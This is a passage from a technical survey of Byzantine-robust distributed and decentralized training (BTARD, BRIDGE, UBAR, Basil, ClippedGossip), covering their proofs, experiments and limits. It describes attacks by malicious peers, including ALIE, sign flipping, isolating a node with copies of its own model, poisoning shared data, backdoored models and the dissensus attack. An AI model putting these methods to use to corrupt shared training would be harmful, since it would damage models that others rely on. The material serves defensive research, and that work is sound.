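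Validators skip their own gradient for the next step, so with m validators among n peers, audits take a fraction m/n of the computing power. With 16 peers, that is one sixteenth for one validator and one eighth for two. Repeating all the work would take half. *SENTINEL* gives the example of 320 machines, 160 of which would only duplicate the others' work.

Clipping added little time when Gorbunov and colleagues measured it for ALBERT-large, a language model. A full step with 16 peers took 28.6 seconds, most of it communication. Three to twenty rounds of clipping took 0.4 to 0.9 seconds on a CPU and less than 0.1 seconds on a GPU. The peers must wait for each other at two points in each step, but one of these waits can happen in the background while they compute their next gradients.

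### What the convergence theorems cover

For a smooth loss, the upper bound on the number of steps BTARD needs is of the same order as for ordinary parallel training without attackers, plus a term for the damage Byzantine peers do before the others ban them. This term grows with the number of peers, the number of Byzantine peers and the gradient noise, and shrinks with more validators.

The extra term matters less as the target accuracy rises, and for a sufficiently strict target, Byzantine peers barely change the total. Halving the target gradient length multiplies the extra term by 4 but the noise term of ordinary training by 16. The extra term grows more slowly because each attacker in BTARD can cheat only a limited number of times on average, and a smaller step size reduces the effect of each false update. In the server method of Karimireddy and colleagues, attackers can take part in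 every round, so their term also grows 16-fold.

The theorems cover far fewer Byzantine peers than the experiments included. They require f ≤ 0.1(n − m), which allows one Byzantine peer among 16 with one validator, or six among 64 with four validators, whereas the experiments used 7 and 31, respectively.

The experiments used clipping with a fixed radius, which neither version of the theorem covers. A fixed radius leaves a lasting bias, because a clipped average can differ from the mean even without attackers. One version of the theorem sets the radius using the exact number of peers that cheat in each step, which nobody knows in practice. The more realistic version sets the radius to infinity, which turns clipping into plain averaging, so its guarantee rests on the distance limit, the audits and the bans.

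### BTARD under attack

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers, 7 of them Byzantine. The Byzantine peers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the others banned them. As validators, they never accused anyone. The attacks were label flipping, ALIE, inner product manipulation, gradients delayed by 1,000 steps, and two that amplified vectors 1,000-fold (sign flipping and sending a shared random direction). The researchers ran each experiment five times with two clipping radii. A radius of τ = 10 clipped almost no vectors during normal training, and τ = 1 clipped almost half.

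The honest peers usually banned all attackers within 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator, training recovered from every attack except ALIE, which required two validators. Weak clipping was more vulnerable to the amplified attacks. Without attacks, final accuracy after 25,000 steps was 0.6% lower than with ordinary all-reduce for τ = 1 and 0.1% higher for τ = 10.

The same paper reports that the other defences, centred clipping and two medians on a trusted server, failed against most of the attacks. The comparison shows the value of bans more than that of block-wise clipping, because the server methods faced seven attackers for the rest of the run, while BTARD usually faced them for at most 150 steps. The 44% Byzantine share is also far beyond what the proof for centred clipping covers.

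In further tests, the attack began at step 10,000, occurred only every tenth step, or involved only 3 Byzantine peers. Attacking less often let attackers stay longer but did less damage at any one time, and one validator was enough with either clipping radius. One validator was also enough against 3 Byzantine peers.

The second model was ALBERT-large, trained on Wikipedia text by 16 machines, 7 of them Byzantine, with one validator. Gradient noise in language models can include rare, very large values, so this test used a version of BTARD with additional gradient clipping. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but recovery took much less time than training from scratch to the earlier loss would have. The largest test used 64 machines, 31 of them Byzantine, and four validators. The honest machines banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal curve after about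 150 steps. This test covered two attacks with one run each.

The ALBERT tests left out ALIE and inner product manipulation because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce at every step to learn the honest average. ALIE was the hardest attack on the image classifier, so it is unclear how many validators a language model would need against it. All the attacks in these experiments used false gradients, so only the proof supports the protection against false results for a block.

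### Why nearly half the peers can be malicious

Honest peers in BTARD check a gradient by recomputing it rather than by voting, and they all reach the same verdict however many Byzantine peers claim otherwise. Signatures prevent a peer from denying what it published, and the broadcasts give all honest peers the same messages on time. Under these conditions, the one-third limit on averaging agreement does not apply.

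Honest peers must still be a majority, mainly because of mutual elimination. Each Byzantine peer can always remove one honest peer along with itself, so if Byzantine peers were at least as numerous, they could remove every honest peer. The check on distances from the result also depends on an honest majority.

BTARD requires reliable timing because it treats a missed deadline as a violation, even though an honest peer may just have a slow connection. If another honest peer then eliminates the slow peer, both leave. With nine honest and seven Byzantine peers, one such mistake leaves seven of each, so honest peers are no longer a majority. Longer deadlines reduce this risk but let Byzantine peers delay every step. Each peer must also be able to contact every other peer directly, which firewalls and home internet connections can make difficult.

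### Private data

The audits work only if the validator has the data used to compute the gradient. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore assume that every peer can access the full training set and samples from it using the public seeds. This assumption also removes the permanent error of order δζ², because all honest peers draw from the same distribution.

If a hospital trained on its own patients' records, for example, no validator could recompute its gradient, so the hospital could flip every label without failing an audit. The permanent error would also return.

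*PoCQ* (2026) proposes a weaker check for such cases. Validators, assigned at random by a public record, compare each update with the others they hold, using measures such as length and direction. This takes a fraction of the time of a training step and requires no access to the data. But it can detect only that an update is unusual, so honest peers with rare data may look suspicious, and attacks that stay within the normal variation among honest updates may pass.

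Public data can still be poisoned. If someone plants false examples in the shared dataset, a validator computes the same poisoned gradient as the peer it audits.

### Hardware that gives different answers

The audits also require honest peers to compute bit-for-bit identical gradients, because even a tiny difference produces an unrelated hash. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down. Adding 0.4 to 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

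Different processors add numbers in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore distinguishes determinism, where one machine always gives the same result, from reproducibility, where different kinds of machine give the same result. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that a different low-level schedule can change the result even on the same hardware.

In BTARD, such differences would make honest peers disagree about who belongs to the group. Suppose an honest validator audits an honest peer with a different type of GPU and gets a different hash. The validator accuses the peer, and everybody recomputes the gradient. Peers with the validator's type of GPU will ban the accused, and peers with the accused's type will ban the validator. The 16-machine ALBERT runs avoided this problem by using the same GPU model, the Tesla T4, in every machine.

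*Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (2025) concludes that these differences rule out exact recomputation as a check. That holds for standard GPU software, but *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that fixes the order of operations in common machine-learning computations so that different GPUs produce the same result. The OPEN-1B project released a tool that can audit any step of its model's pretraining and runs on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips.

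The alternative is to tolerate small differences. *OVIG* (2026), a method for auditing outsourced training, accepts numerically different runs as honest if they follow the declared procedure. BTARD could not do this with hashes alone, because a hash does not show how close two vectors are. Peers would have to exchange the gradients themselves during an audit. Any tolerance would also leave some room for false updates, which an attacker could push in the same direction at every step.

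### Letting new peers join

The version of BTARD described so far starts with a fixed list of peers that can only shrink. In an open project, a banned attacker could return under a new name, or one attacker could join under hundreds of names and gain a majority. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest preventing such Sybil attacks by registering and identifying all participants in advance. Gorbunov and colleagues instead require newcomers to prove they have done honest computing work.

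A newcomer computes gradients on its assigned batches and publishes their hashes, but the other peers leave these gradients out of the average. The newcomer also cannot combine blocks or act as a validator. Randomly chosen validators audit some of its gradients, and it becomes a full member once it has passed T audits. A single missing or false hash leads to a ban, both before and after admission. The number of newcomers on probation is capped at half the number of full members, and other newcomers wait in a queue.

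This makes it counterproductive to split one computer across several identities. Suppose an attacker has one GPU and divides its time equally between two identities, computing honestly for each. Each identity passes an audit with probability one half, so with T = 10 it gains admission with probability 1/1,024. The attacker gets 0.002 admitted identities on average, compared with one if it had used the GPU for a single identity. An attacker's influence is therefore roughly proportional to its computing power. Byzantine validators can approve each other without doing any work and use the time they save to support more identities, so the defense requires attackers to hold somewhat less than half of the total computing power.

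With 16 full members, 7 of them Byzantine, and one validator, a newcomer on probation waits about 28 steps on average for each audit by an honest validator. At T = 100, probation lasts about 2,800 steps, during which the newcomer's gradients do not contribute to the model. T has to be large enough for training to recover from one attack before the same attacker can return. Gorbunov and colleagues estimate from their experiments that probation lasting 10% of the training time is more than enough when nearly half the peers are Byzantine, and that 1% is enough when about a fifth are.

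The BTARD paper describes the admission rule as a heuristic and does not prove convergence for it. The convergence theorems assume that each attacker can cheat only a limited number of times before a permanent ban. But in an open project, a banned attacker can serve another probation and cheat again for as long as it is willing to spend the computing time.

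## Filtering at each node: BRIDGE, UBAR and Basil

BTARD and the agreement methods need every peer to contact every other peer, but a gossip node receives models only from its neighbours and has to evaluate them by itself. Some early Byzantine-resilient versions of gossip discard models with extreme values, and others test how well each model performs on the node's own data.

### Trimming neighbours' models

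Researchers first studied nodes that each hold a single number. LeBlanc and colleagues (2013) analysed resilient consensus, in which each node repeatedly discards its neighbours' most extreme values and averages the rest until the honest nodes agree. Su and Vaidya (2016) and Sundaram and Gharesifard (2018) extended this from agreeing on a number to minimising a loss with one parameter.

*ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) applied the same idea to models with many parameters. Earlier methods for whole vectors required each node's neighbourhood to grow with the number of parameters. ByRDiE avoids this by coordinate descent, in which the nodes update one parameter at a time, using trimmed means of their neighbours' values, and hold the rest fixed. This is slow for large models, since a single pass over a million parameters takes at least a million successive exchanges, each with a new gradient computation.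 *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the nodes cannot update the parameters in parallel because the gradient for each one depends on the current values of the others.

BRIDGE, introduced by Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, updates all the parameters at once. In each round, node i receives its neighbours' models. In every coordinate, it drops the f largest and f smallest of their values and averages the rest with its own value, which it never drops. It then takes a gradient step from the result y_i:

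x_i ← y_i − ηg_i,

where g_i is the gradient at the node's old model x_i. Suppose f = 1 and a node at 5.0 receives 4.9, 5.1, 5.2 and −100. It drops −100 and 5.2, and averages 4.9, 5.1 and 5.0 to get 5.0.

A node needs at least 2f + 1 neighbours for any of their values to remain after filtering, where f is the number of Byzantine nodes in the whole network, because they might all be neighbours of the same node. With 4 Byzantine nodes among 50, every node needs at least 9 neighbours, even if none of its own neighbours is Byzantine. Yang and Bajwa consider such worst-case requirements unavoidable for methods that filter locally.

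BRIDGE can also use the median, Krum, or Krum followed by trimming. Fang and colleagues list smaller minimum neighbourhood sizes for the first two, one neighbour for the median and f + 3 for Krum, but these minimums only ensure that the formulas can be computed. With f = 4, for example, Krum could run with seven neighbours, four of them Byzantine. The convergence proof covers only the trimmed mean.

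### When trimming cuts a network in two

Nodes can fail to agree even when each has 2f + 1 neighbours. Suppose six honest nodes form two triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, joined by the links 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6. Every node has three neighbours, as f = 1 requires. The nodes in the first triangle hold the value 0, and those in the second hold 1. Node 1 receives 0, 0 and 1, drops the 1 and one of the zeros, and stays at 0. The other nodes also keep their values, so the two triangles never agree, even without an attack. He et al. later demonstrated this kind of blockage in training experiments.

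Adding the links 1–5, 2–6 and 3–4 solves the problem. Node 1 now receives 0, 0, 1 and 1, keeps one of each, and moves to 1/3.

| Node | Starting value | Neighbours in the prism | Value after one round | Neighbours with three more links | Value after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 3, 5 | 0 | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 6 | 0 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1/3 |
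| 4 | 1 | 1, 5, 6 | 1 | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2/3 |

ByRDiE and BRIDGE both assume a condition that rules out the prism. After all Byzantine nodes and any f incoming links at each honest node are removed, the remaining network must contain a group of at least f + 1 nodes from which information can still reach every node, whichever links are chosen. The removed links represent honest neighbours whose values get no weight after trimming. Trimming drops 2f values, but every surviving value lies between the dropped extremes, so the result can always be written as a weighted average of honest values in which at most f honest neighbours have no weight.

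In the prism, deleting each node's incoming link from the other triangle disconnects the two triangles. In the denser network, suppose node 6 is Byzantine. Each of the other five nodes has at least three honest neighbours, so after the deletions it still receives from at least two. Any group that receives nothing from outside must therefore have at least three members, and five nodes cannot form two disjoint groups of that size. Some group of at least three can therefore reach all five. The network is symmetric, so the same holds whichever node is Byzantine.

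Node 6 can still slow the others down. If it sends 0 to nodes 2 and 3, and 1 to nodes 4 and 5, the honest nodes move to 1/3, 0, 0, 2/3 and 2/3. Their spread falls from 1 to 2/3, whereas it would have fallen to 1/3 without the attack.

Nobody knows an efficient way to check the condition for a large network. Fang and colleagues observed that random networks often meet it when every node has more than 2f neighbours, but the prism shows that this doesn't guarantee it. The check also requires a full list of the links, which the nodes of a gossip network usually don't have.

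### What BRIDGE's proof establishes

The theorem for BRIDGE assumes identically distributed data and either a strongly convex loss or a starting point close enough to a solution around which the loss is strongly convex. The honest nodes' models then converge to each other and approach the solution to within a statistical error of order √(d‖α‖²/N), for d parameters and N examples per node. The vector α contains unknown weights, one for each honest node, that add up to 1. The benefit of cooperation depends on how evenly trimming spreads these weights, from the full benefit when all r honest nodes have equal weight (‖α‖² = 1/r) to none when one node has all the weight (‖α‖² = 1).

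The proven speed of agreement is too low to be of much practical use. In the six-node network with node 6 Byzantine, there are 324 ways to delete the links, so the proof's formula guarantees only that the bound on disagreement shrinks by one part in about 10¹³⁶⁹ every 1,620 rounds. In the example above, the spread fell by a third in a single round, even under attack.

Fang and colleagues tested BRIDGE by training linear classifiers on MNIST with 50 nodes, where each pair had a link with probability one half. Two or four Byzantine nodes sent random vectors, which trimming removes easily. Against the subtler attacks in MoNNA's tests, BRIDGE did no better than random guessing.

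### Attacking nodes several links away

A Byzantine node can affect distant nodes even though it has no direct contact with most of the network. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that under plain gossip averaging, one attacker can add any vector to the model of any node it can reach through honest ones.

In the earlier circle of five nodes with weights of one third, suppose node 5 wants to raise the model of node 2, which is not its neighbour, by 1. It sends a model that is 9 too high. After one round, its neighbours, nodes 1 and 4, are 3 too high. Node 5 then behaves honestly, and after the next round node 2 is 1 too high. In general, the attacker takes the shift it wants and multiplies it once for each honest node on the path, including the target, by that node's number of neighbours plus one. For a target four links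 away, with ten neighbours at every node, the error in the false message must be 11⁴ = 14,641 times as large as the shift.

A trimmed mean would remove such an enormous value at the first honest node. The theorem covers only plain averaging, so it does not show that BRIDGE has the same weakness. But robust rules still let an attacker shift its direct neighbours' models slightly, and those neighbours then pass on the shift in models that look legitimate because honest nodes sent them.

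### UBAR: filtering by distance, then by loss

Guo and colleagues' defence is UBAR, which they first called MOZI. Like MoNNA, it compares neighbours' models with the node's own, but it adds a test on the node's own data. In each round, a node filters its neighbours' models in two stages:

1. It keeps the share ρ of models nearest to its own, where ρ is the assumed share of honest neighbours.
2. It computes the loss of each remaining model on its current batch of training examples, and keeps those whose loss is no higher than its own model's. If there are none, it keeps the one with the lowest loss.

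The node averages the models it has kept, mixes the average with its own model, and takes a gradient step. With ten neighbours and ρ = 0.4, for example, it first selects the four nearest models. If their losses are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 and its own model's loss is 1.0, it keeps and averages the first two.

The loss test is meant to catch attacks such as ALIE, which a distance test can miss. The distance test comes first because it takes less computation and reduces the number of models whose loss the node must compute. Neither test relies on a majority vote, so Guo and colleagues claim that UBAR can tolerate any number of Byzantine nodes, provided the honest ones remain connected.

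This claim needs a qualification, because Byzantine neighbours can isolate a node without corrupting its model. Suppose six of a node's ten neighbours are Byzantine, and each sends it a copy of the node's current model. The copies are at distance zero and have the same loss as the node's model, so they pass both tests and fill all four places in the first stage. The node then averages its model with identical copies and learns nothing from its honest neighbours. The attacker must know the node's current model, which the usual threat model allows.

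Setting the share ρ is a related problem, because a node cannot observe how many of its neighbours are honest. Guo and colleagues suggest that a node with no information assume it has one honest neighbour, so only the nearest model passes the first stage. A single Byzantine neighbour could then isolate the node by sending such a copy.

In the main tests, 30 honest nodes trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and any two nodes were linked with probability 0.4. Byzantine nodes made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network. They sent random models, flipped the signs of their parameters, or used an attack designed to hide among honest models. Guo and colleagues report the accuracy of the worst honest node, a demanding measure because one isolated or corrupted node is enough to lower it. UBAR withstood all three attacks at every Byzantine share. BRIDGE and the median failed on CIFAR-10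 when only 10% of nodes used the attack designed to hide, and every method except UBAR failed when half the nodes used it.

BRIDGE converged poorly on CIFAR-10 even without attackers, so attacks don't account for all of its failures. None of the attacks copied a node's own model, and all nodes had identically distributed data. Fang and colleagues also criticise MOZI's convergence analysis for assuming that Byzantine models are always outliers, an assumption that subtle attacks are designed to violate.

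Filtering took 0.55 seconds per iteration with 30 nodes, compared with 0.43 for BRIDGE, 4.36 for Krum and 0.05 for plain averaging. Computing the gradients took about 0.05 seconds, so filtering took up most of the computing time in this simulation.

### Basil: one node at a time

*Basil* (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) kept the loss test but abandoned parallel training. The nodes form a logical ring, an agreed order in which they take turns training. Each node passes the next a complete model, rather than a sum as in ring all-reduce, so the recipient can test it.

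In Basil, the nodes form a ring, and each stores the latest models from the S nodes before it. When its turn comes, it computes the loss of each stored model on a batch of its own data and chooses the model with the lowest loss. It takes one gradient step from that model and sends the result to the next S nodes. Suppose nodes 3 and 6 in a ring of six are Byzantine and S = 3. Node 1 holds models from nodes 4, 5 and 6. If their losses are 0.85, 0.80 and 2.00, it continues from node 5's model and ignores node 6's.

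With S = f + 1, every node has at least one honest model to choose from, even if all the Byzantine nodes sit in a row. A smaller S reduces traffic and usually works if the nodes are ordered randomly. With 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, using S = 10 instead of 34 leaves at most about a 0.05% chance that ten or more Byzantine nodes sit in a row and cut the ring. If S is too low, training can fail, as it did in every test with S = 2.

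To generate the random order, each node sorts all the nodes' identifiers and shuffles them with a shared seed. Elkordy and colleagues suggest using the number of nodes as the seed. An attacker who could choose its own identifiers might predict this shuffle and pick identifiers that place its nodes in a row. The paper assumes that nobody can forge an identity, but a joint random draw like BTARD's would be a safer source for the seed.

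Elkordy and colleagues also prove convergence for convex losses and identically distributed data, but the proof has two serious weaknesses. It assumes that every Byzantine model has a higher expected loss than every honest one, which excludes any attack that gets past the loss test. It also needs each honest step to lower the expected loss. The inequality in the proof ensures this only for step sizes of at most C/L, where L is the smoothness constant and C is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the expected squared length of a noisy one. Since C is at most 1, this limit is at most 1/L, but the theorem requires a step size of at least 1/L.

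### Where the 16-point gain comes from

Basil's main result is a test accuracy about 16 percentage points higher than UBAR's on CIFAR-10. The experiment had 100 nodes, and the 33 Byzantine ones sent models filled with random numbers. The honest nodes had identically distributed data and trained a network of about 118,000 parameters, with S = 10. Basil reached UBAR's best accuracy in about 100 rounds, while UBAR took 500. Basil was also more accurate than UBAR under random sign flips and under an attack that keeps malicious models similar to honest ones.

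Much of this 16-point lead comes from sequential training rather than filtering. Elkordy and colleagues count one trip round the ring as one round, because it involves as many gradient computations as one parallel round of UBAR. But up to 67 honest nodes improve the same model one after another in that trip, whereas in a parallel round each node takes one step and then averages with its neighbours. Even with no attackers, Basil converged much faster than both UBAR and plain gossip, and the same ring without any filter did better still.

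Sequential training makes each round slow because only one node works at a time. Basil+ reduces the delay by dividing the nodes into groups, each with its own ring. After one or more trips round each ring, several nodes at the end of the first group send their models to the second. Each recipient picks the received model with the lowest loss and averages it with its own. The results then pass to the third group, and so on. The averages are weighted so that every group has an equal share, and the final average is sent back to all groups.

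In a test with a fifth of the nodes Byzantine, 16 groups of 25 nodes reached an accuracy 20 points higher than one group of 25. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that the 16 groups took only 1.5 times as long, assuming that sending a model, testing a set of models and taking a gradient step take equal time. The larger system also had 16 times as much training data, because each node held an equal share of a dataset divided among 400 nodes.

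### When a low local loss is misleading

A loss test measures how well a model fits one node's data, and a good fit does not always mean that the sender is honest. Suppose a node has only pictures of the digit 3. An honest neighbour that has seen only 7s sends a model that labels everything a 7, and the node rejects it because its loss is very high. A Byzantine neighbour sends a model that labels everything a 3, and the node accepts it because its loss is very low, although the model is useless for the other nine digits.

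Elkordy and colleagues raise the first half of this objection themselves and test it. They sorted CIFAR-10 by class and gave each node images from only one class. UBAR failed even without an attack, apparently because nodes found no neighbour's model better than their own and stopped learning from each other. Without an attack, Basil still learned something because each node must continue from a model it has received, but its accuracy was low. When Byzantine nodes sent random models or flipped signs, both methods failed completely.

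Guo and colleagues designed UBAR for identically distributed data and left other cases to future work. Elkordy and colleagues instead make the nodes' data more alike. Before training, each node shares a small part of its non-sensitive data through a procedure called anonymous cyclic data sharing. The nodes in a group pass a collection of images round a ring. Each node adds its own batch, shuffles the collection and sends it on. On later trips, it replaces its old batch with a new one. Recipients usually cannot tell which member of the group supplied an image, although on the first trip the second node knows that everything came from the first. Two colluding nodes could also compare the collection before and after a third node has handled it. Finally, one node per group sends the collected images to the other groups.

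With 5% of each node's data shared, Basil withstood random-model and sign-flip attacks, while UBAR's accuracy remained low. Under random-model attacks, Basil gave reasonable results even with 0.5% shared. When 100 nodes each share 25 of their 500 images, the exchange takes about 11 seconds at 100 megabits per second and adds about 4% to the communication of a 500-round run.

This reply works only if the nodes are allowed to share some representative data, which hospitals, for example, might not be. Elkordy and colleagues present the procedure as protection against software and hardware faults, but a malicious node could exploit it by adding mislabelled images to the collection. Those images would influence both the honest nodes' training and their loss tests, and the anonymity would make it hard to find out who supplied them.

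Sharing data also does not stop a model with a backdoor, which can classify clean images correctly and so have a normal loss on honest data. UBAR's distance test offers some protection. If ρ is no larger than the true share of honest neighbours, no model that passes is further from the node's own than the furthest honest neighbour's. Basil has no distance test, and a node that accepts a poisoned model discards its previous one.

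## Gossip with clipping on sparse networks: ClippedGossip

In the six-node prism, trimming stopped honest nodes from agreeing even without an attack. He et al. found the same failure in full training runs, where they connected 20 honest nodes as two cliques of ten. Every node is linked to all the others in its clique, but only one link joins the two cliques. They compare this layout to continents that have dense networks of their own and one undersea cable between them.

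### Two cliques and one link

In one test on MNIST, the nodes in clique A had only the digits 0 to 4, and those in clique B only 5 to 9. With the trimmed mean, the geometric median or UBAR, the average model of clique A reached only about 50% accuracy, which is what a model can achieve if it has learned five of the ten digits. Only one node in each clique receives a model from the other clique. The filters discard that model as an outlier because it comes from different digits and the models from the node's own clique outnumber it. Plain gossip averaging does not have this problem, and ClippedGossip, the method that He and colleagues propose, learned about as well.

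When both cliques had all ten digits, the filters reached good accuracy, since each clique could learn everything from its own data. But cliques can each be accurate without agreeing on a model. On CIFAR-10, again with the same kind of data everywhere, the trimmed mean and the geometric median produced models whose average within a clique had over 80% accuracy. The average over all 20 nodes had less than 30%, because the cliques had settled on different solutions.

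He and colleagues tried two remedies on the digits. Bucketing in groups of two models lifted the trimmed mean above 50%, but it improved the geometric median by only one percentage point and hardly changed UBAR. The other remedy, adding one randomly placed link between the cliques, raised the spectral gap γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. In this work, γ is the minimum fraction by which one round of plain averaging reduces the honest models' distance from their common mean, so that distance halves within 45 rounds at 0.0154 and within 24 at 0.0286. Plain averaging and ClippedGossip converged faster with the extra link, but the three filters stayed at 50% because they discarded the additional model as well. Only bucketing and the extra link together lifted every method above 50%.

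Each of these results comes from a single run, but the cause is easy to reproduce by hand, and random variation is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

### Clipping around a node's own model

ClippedGossip, which other papers call self-centred clipping, SCC or SCClip, shortens the difference between a neighbour's model and the node's own instead of discarding the neighbour's model. Node i computes

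x_i ← x_i + Σ_j W_ij · clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i),

where W_ij is the weight of neighbour j and clip shortens a vector to length τ_i if it is longer.

Suppose a node in clique A and two of its neighbours in that clique hold the value 0, a neighbour in clique B holds 1, and the fourth neighbour is Byzantine. The node gives each of the five models, including its own, a weight of 0.2. If the Byzantine neighbour sends 0, the trimmed mean drops the 1 and one of the zeros, and the node stays at 0. ClippedGossip with τ = 1 moves it to 0.2, as plain averaging would. If the Byzantine neighbour sends 100 instead, plain averaging moves the node to 20.2, and ClippedGossip moves it to 0.4.

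A server can clip around the previous round's aggregate, but gossip nodes have no common aggregate. In ClippedGossip, each node instead clips its neighbours' models around its own, the only model certain to be honest. A Byzantine neighbour can then shift the node by at most its weight times the clipping radius τ, so the node doesn't need an honest majority among its neighbours. If all honest nodes already agree, setting τ to zero keeps them in agreement whatever the attackers send.

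The best radius balances two errors. Let S be the weighted sum of squared distances to the honest neighbours, Σ_j W_ij‖x_j − x_i‖², and let δ_i be the total weight of the Byzantine neighbours. Clipping takes away at most S/τ from the honest neighbours' combined pull, while the Byzantine neighbours can shift the node by at most δ_iτ. The two errors are equal when

τ_i = √(S/δ_i),

and He and colleagues use this radius in their proofs, with expected squared distances in S. In the example, S and δ_i are both 0.2, so τ is 1. With τ = 0.5, the pull from clique B would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. With τ = 2, the attacker could shift the node by 0.4 instead of 0.2.

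In training, each honest node updates its momentum, takes a local step, exchanges the resulting model with its neighbours and applies the clipped average. If the model is M bytes, a node with four neighbours sends 4M bytes per step regardless of the network's size, whereas in MoNNA each peer's traffic grows with the number of peers.

### Weight counts, not the number of attackers

Since a Byzantine node can send each neighbour a different model, the guarantees for ClippedGossip depend on δ, here the largest total weight that any honest node gives to its Byzantine neighbours. Even a large group of Byzantine nodes can do little if honest nodes give them very little weight.

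Nodes can set the weights without a coordinator. In the Metropolis–Hastings scheme, which He and colleagues use, neighbours i and j tell each other how many neighbours they have, d_i and d_j, and give their link the weight 1/(max(d_i, d_j) + 1). A Byzantine node can understate its count to gain weight, but its weight at node i cannot exceed 1/(d_i + 1). If node i has four neighbours, this limit is 0.2, the weight in the example.

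He et al. point out that honest nodes can reduce δ by giving more weight to their own models. On a slowly mixing network, however, this can increase the permanent error in training. If every node halves the weight of all its neighbours, δ and γ both halve, which doubles δ/γ², the ratio that determines that error.

The spectral gap describes the honest network left after removing all Byzantine nodes and their links, so nobody can compute it in advance. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) notes that such guarantees therefore depend heavily on where the attackers are in the network. For example, two Byzantine nodes can do much more harm next to the only link between cliques than deep inside a clique.

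### What the theorems guarantee

Let ρ² bound the consensus distance before a round of ClippedGossip. He and colleagues prove that after the round, the honest models' average squared distance from their old mean is at most

(1 − γ + c√δ)²·ρ²,

and that the mean itself has moved by a squared distance of at most c²δρ², where c is a constant. Without attackers, the formula reduces to the usual rate for plain averaging. With attackers, it promises progress only if c√δ is smaller than γ. Otherwise the attackers may add disagreement faster than averaging removes it.

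For training, He and colleagues make the same assumptions about the loss, the gradient noise σ² and the heterogeneity ζ² as in the server analysis. They require the honest network to be connected, but not densely, which is much weaker than BRIDGE's condition. They also require δ to be at most of order γ². After T steps, the average squared length of the gradient at the honest nodes' mean model is then at most of order

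(δ/γ²)·ζ² + σ·√((L·F₀/T)·(δ/γ² + 1/n)),

plus terms that shrink faster with T. L and F₀ have the same meaning as in the server bound. The paper's short statement of the theorem leaves γ out of the noise term, but the full version includes it. The consensus distance falls like ζ²/(γ²T), so the honest nodes also come to agree.

This is essentially the server bound with δ/γ² in place of δ. When every honest node is linked to every other with equal weight, γ = 1 and the permanent error is of order δζ², the best that any server can achieve. On a sparse network, the error bound is larger by a factor of 1/γ². For the two cliques, that factor is about 4,200 with one link between them and about 1,200 with two, so adding one well-placed link lowers the bound by more than two thirds.

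He et al. conclude from the case γ = 1 that training without a trusted server need not be significantly slower. The theorem supports this for the number of steps but not for traffic, because when γ = 1 every node must send its model to every other node.

The constants are a more serious limitation. In the proof, c is √32, so a round is certain to reduce disagreement only if δ is below γ²/32. He and colleagues give γ = 0.35 and δ = 10% as a case where ClippedGossip provably works, but their constant allows a δ of only about 0.4% at that γ. The training theorem requires the stricter δ ≤ γ²/10,240. At γ = 0.35 and with equal weights, a node with one Byzantine neighbour would need more than 80,000 neighbours to meet this condition. The permanent error also has a factor of 32,000. He and colleagues acknowledge that a more careful proof could improve these numbers and that the method tolerates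 far more attackers in practice. As with MoNNA, the theorem mainly shows how the error scales.

### How one attacker with two links can prevent agreement

No algorithm can guarantee agreement on every connected network, however few links the attackers control. He and colleagues prove this with two cliques, A and B, of n honest nodes each. One link connects the cliques, and a single Byzantine node has one link to each of them. All nodes in A hold the value 0. Two cases are possible:

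- All nodes in B also hold 0. The Byzantine node pretends to belong to a third clique in which everybody holds 1. The honest mean is 0.
- All nodes in B hold 1. The Byzantine node pretends to belong to a clique in which everybody holds 0. The honest mean is 0.5.

In both cases, A has one link to a clique that appears to hold 0 and one link to a clique that appears to hold 1. The nodes in A cannot tell from what they receive which clique is real. They must therefore produce the same output in both cases, so each is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the cases.

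Larger cliques do not reduce the error. It remains 0.25 whether the cliques have ten nodes each, so that the attacker controls 2 of 93 links, or a hundred, so that it controls 2 of 9,903. The argument resembles the proof of the one-third limit for three peers, except that a clique replaces each honest peer. The Byzantine node can impersonate a clique because A receives all outside information through two links.

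The proof relies on A being unable to check who exists beyond its direct neighbours. If all nodes had a complete list of participants and could verify their signatures, A could notice that nobody in the invented clique is on it. He et al. rule this out for sparse networks because every node would need an identity known to all others, and the protocols that use such identities require traffic that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

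This result does not establish that the condition on δ and γ² cannot be improved, although He et al. also cite it as evidence for that. In this network, the Byzantine weight at the node next to the attacker is of order 1/n, while γ is of order 1/n², so a much milder condition, with δ below γ instead of γ², would also exclude the network. Gaucher et al. later derived tighter limits.

He et al. conjecture that when δ is too large for the theorem to apply, honest nodes running ClippedGossip still agree within each part of the network that the attackers have not cut off. They leave the proof to future work.

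### The dissensus attack

The two-clique argument also suggested a practical attack. ALIE and inner product manipulation try to push the honest nodes in a wrong direction. The **dissensus attack** instead tries to keep them apart. A Byzantine neighbour of node i adds up the pull of all honest neighbours and sends a model that pulls the opposite way:

x_i − ε·(Σ_k W_ik(x_k − x_i))/δ_i,

where the sum runs over the honest neighbours and ε sets the strength of the attack. With ε = 1 and plain averaging, the false pull cancels the honest one exactly, so the node ends the round where it started, as if it had no neighbours. With ε > 1, it moves away from them.

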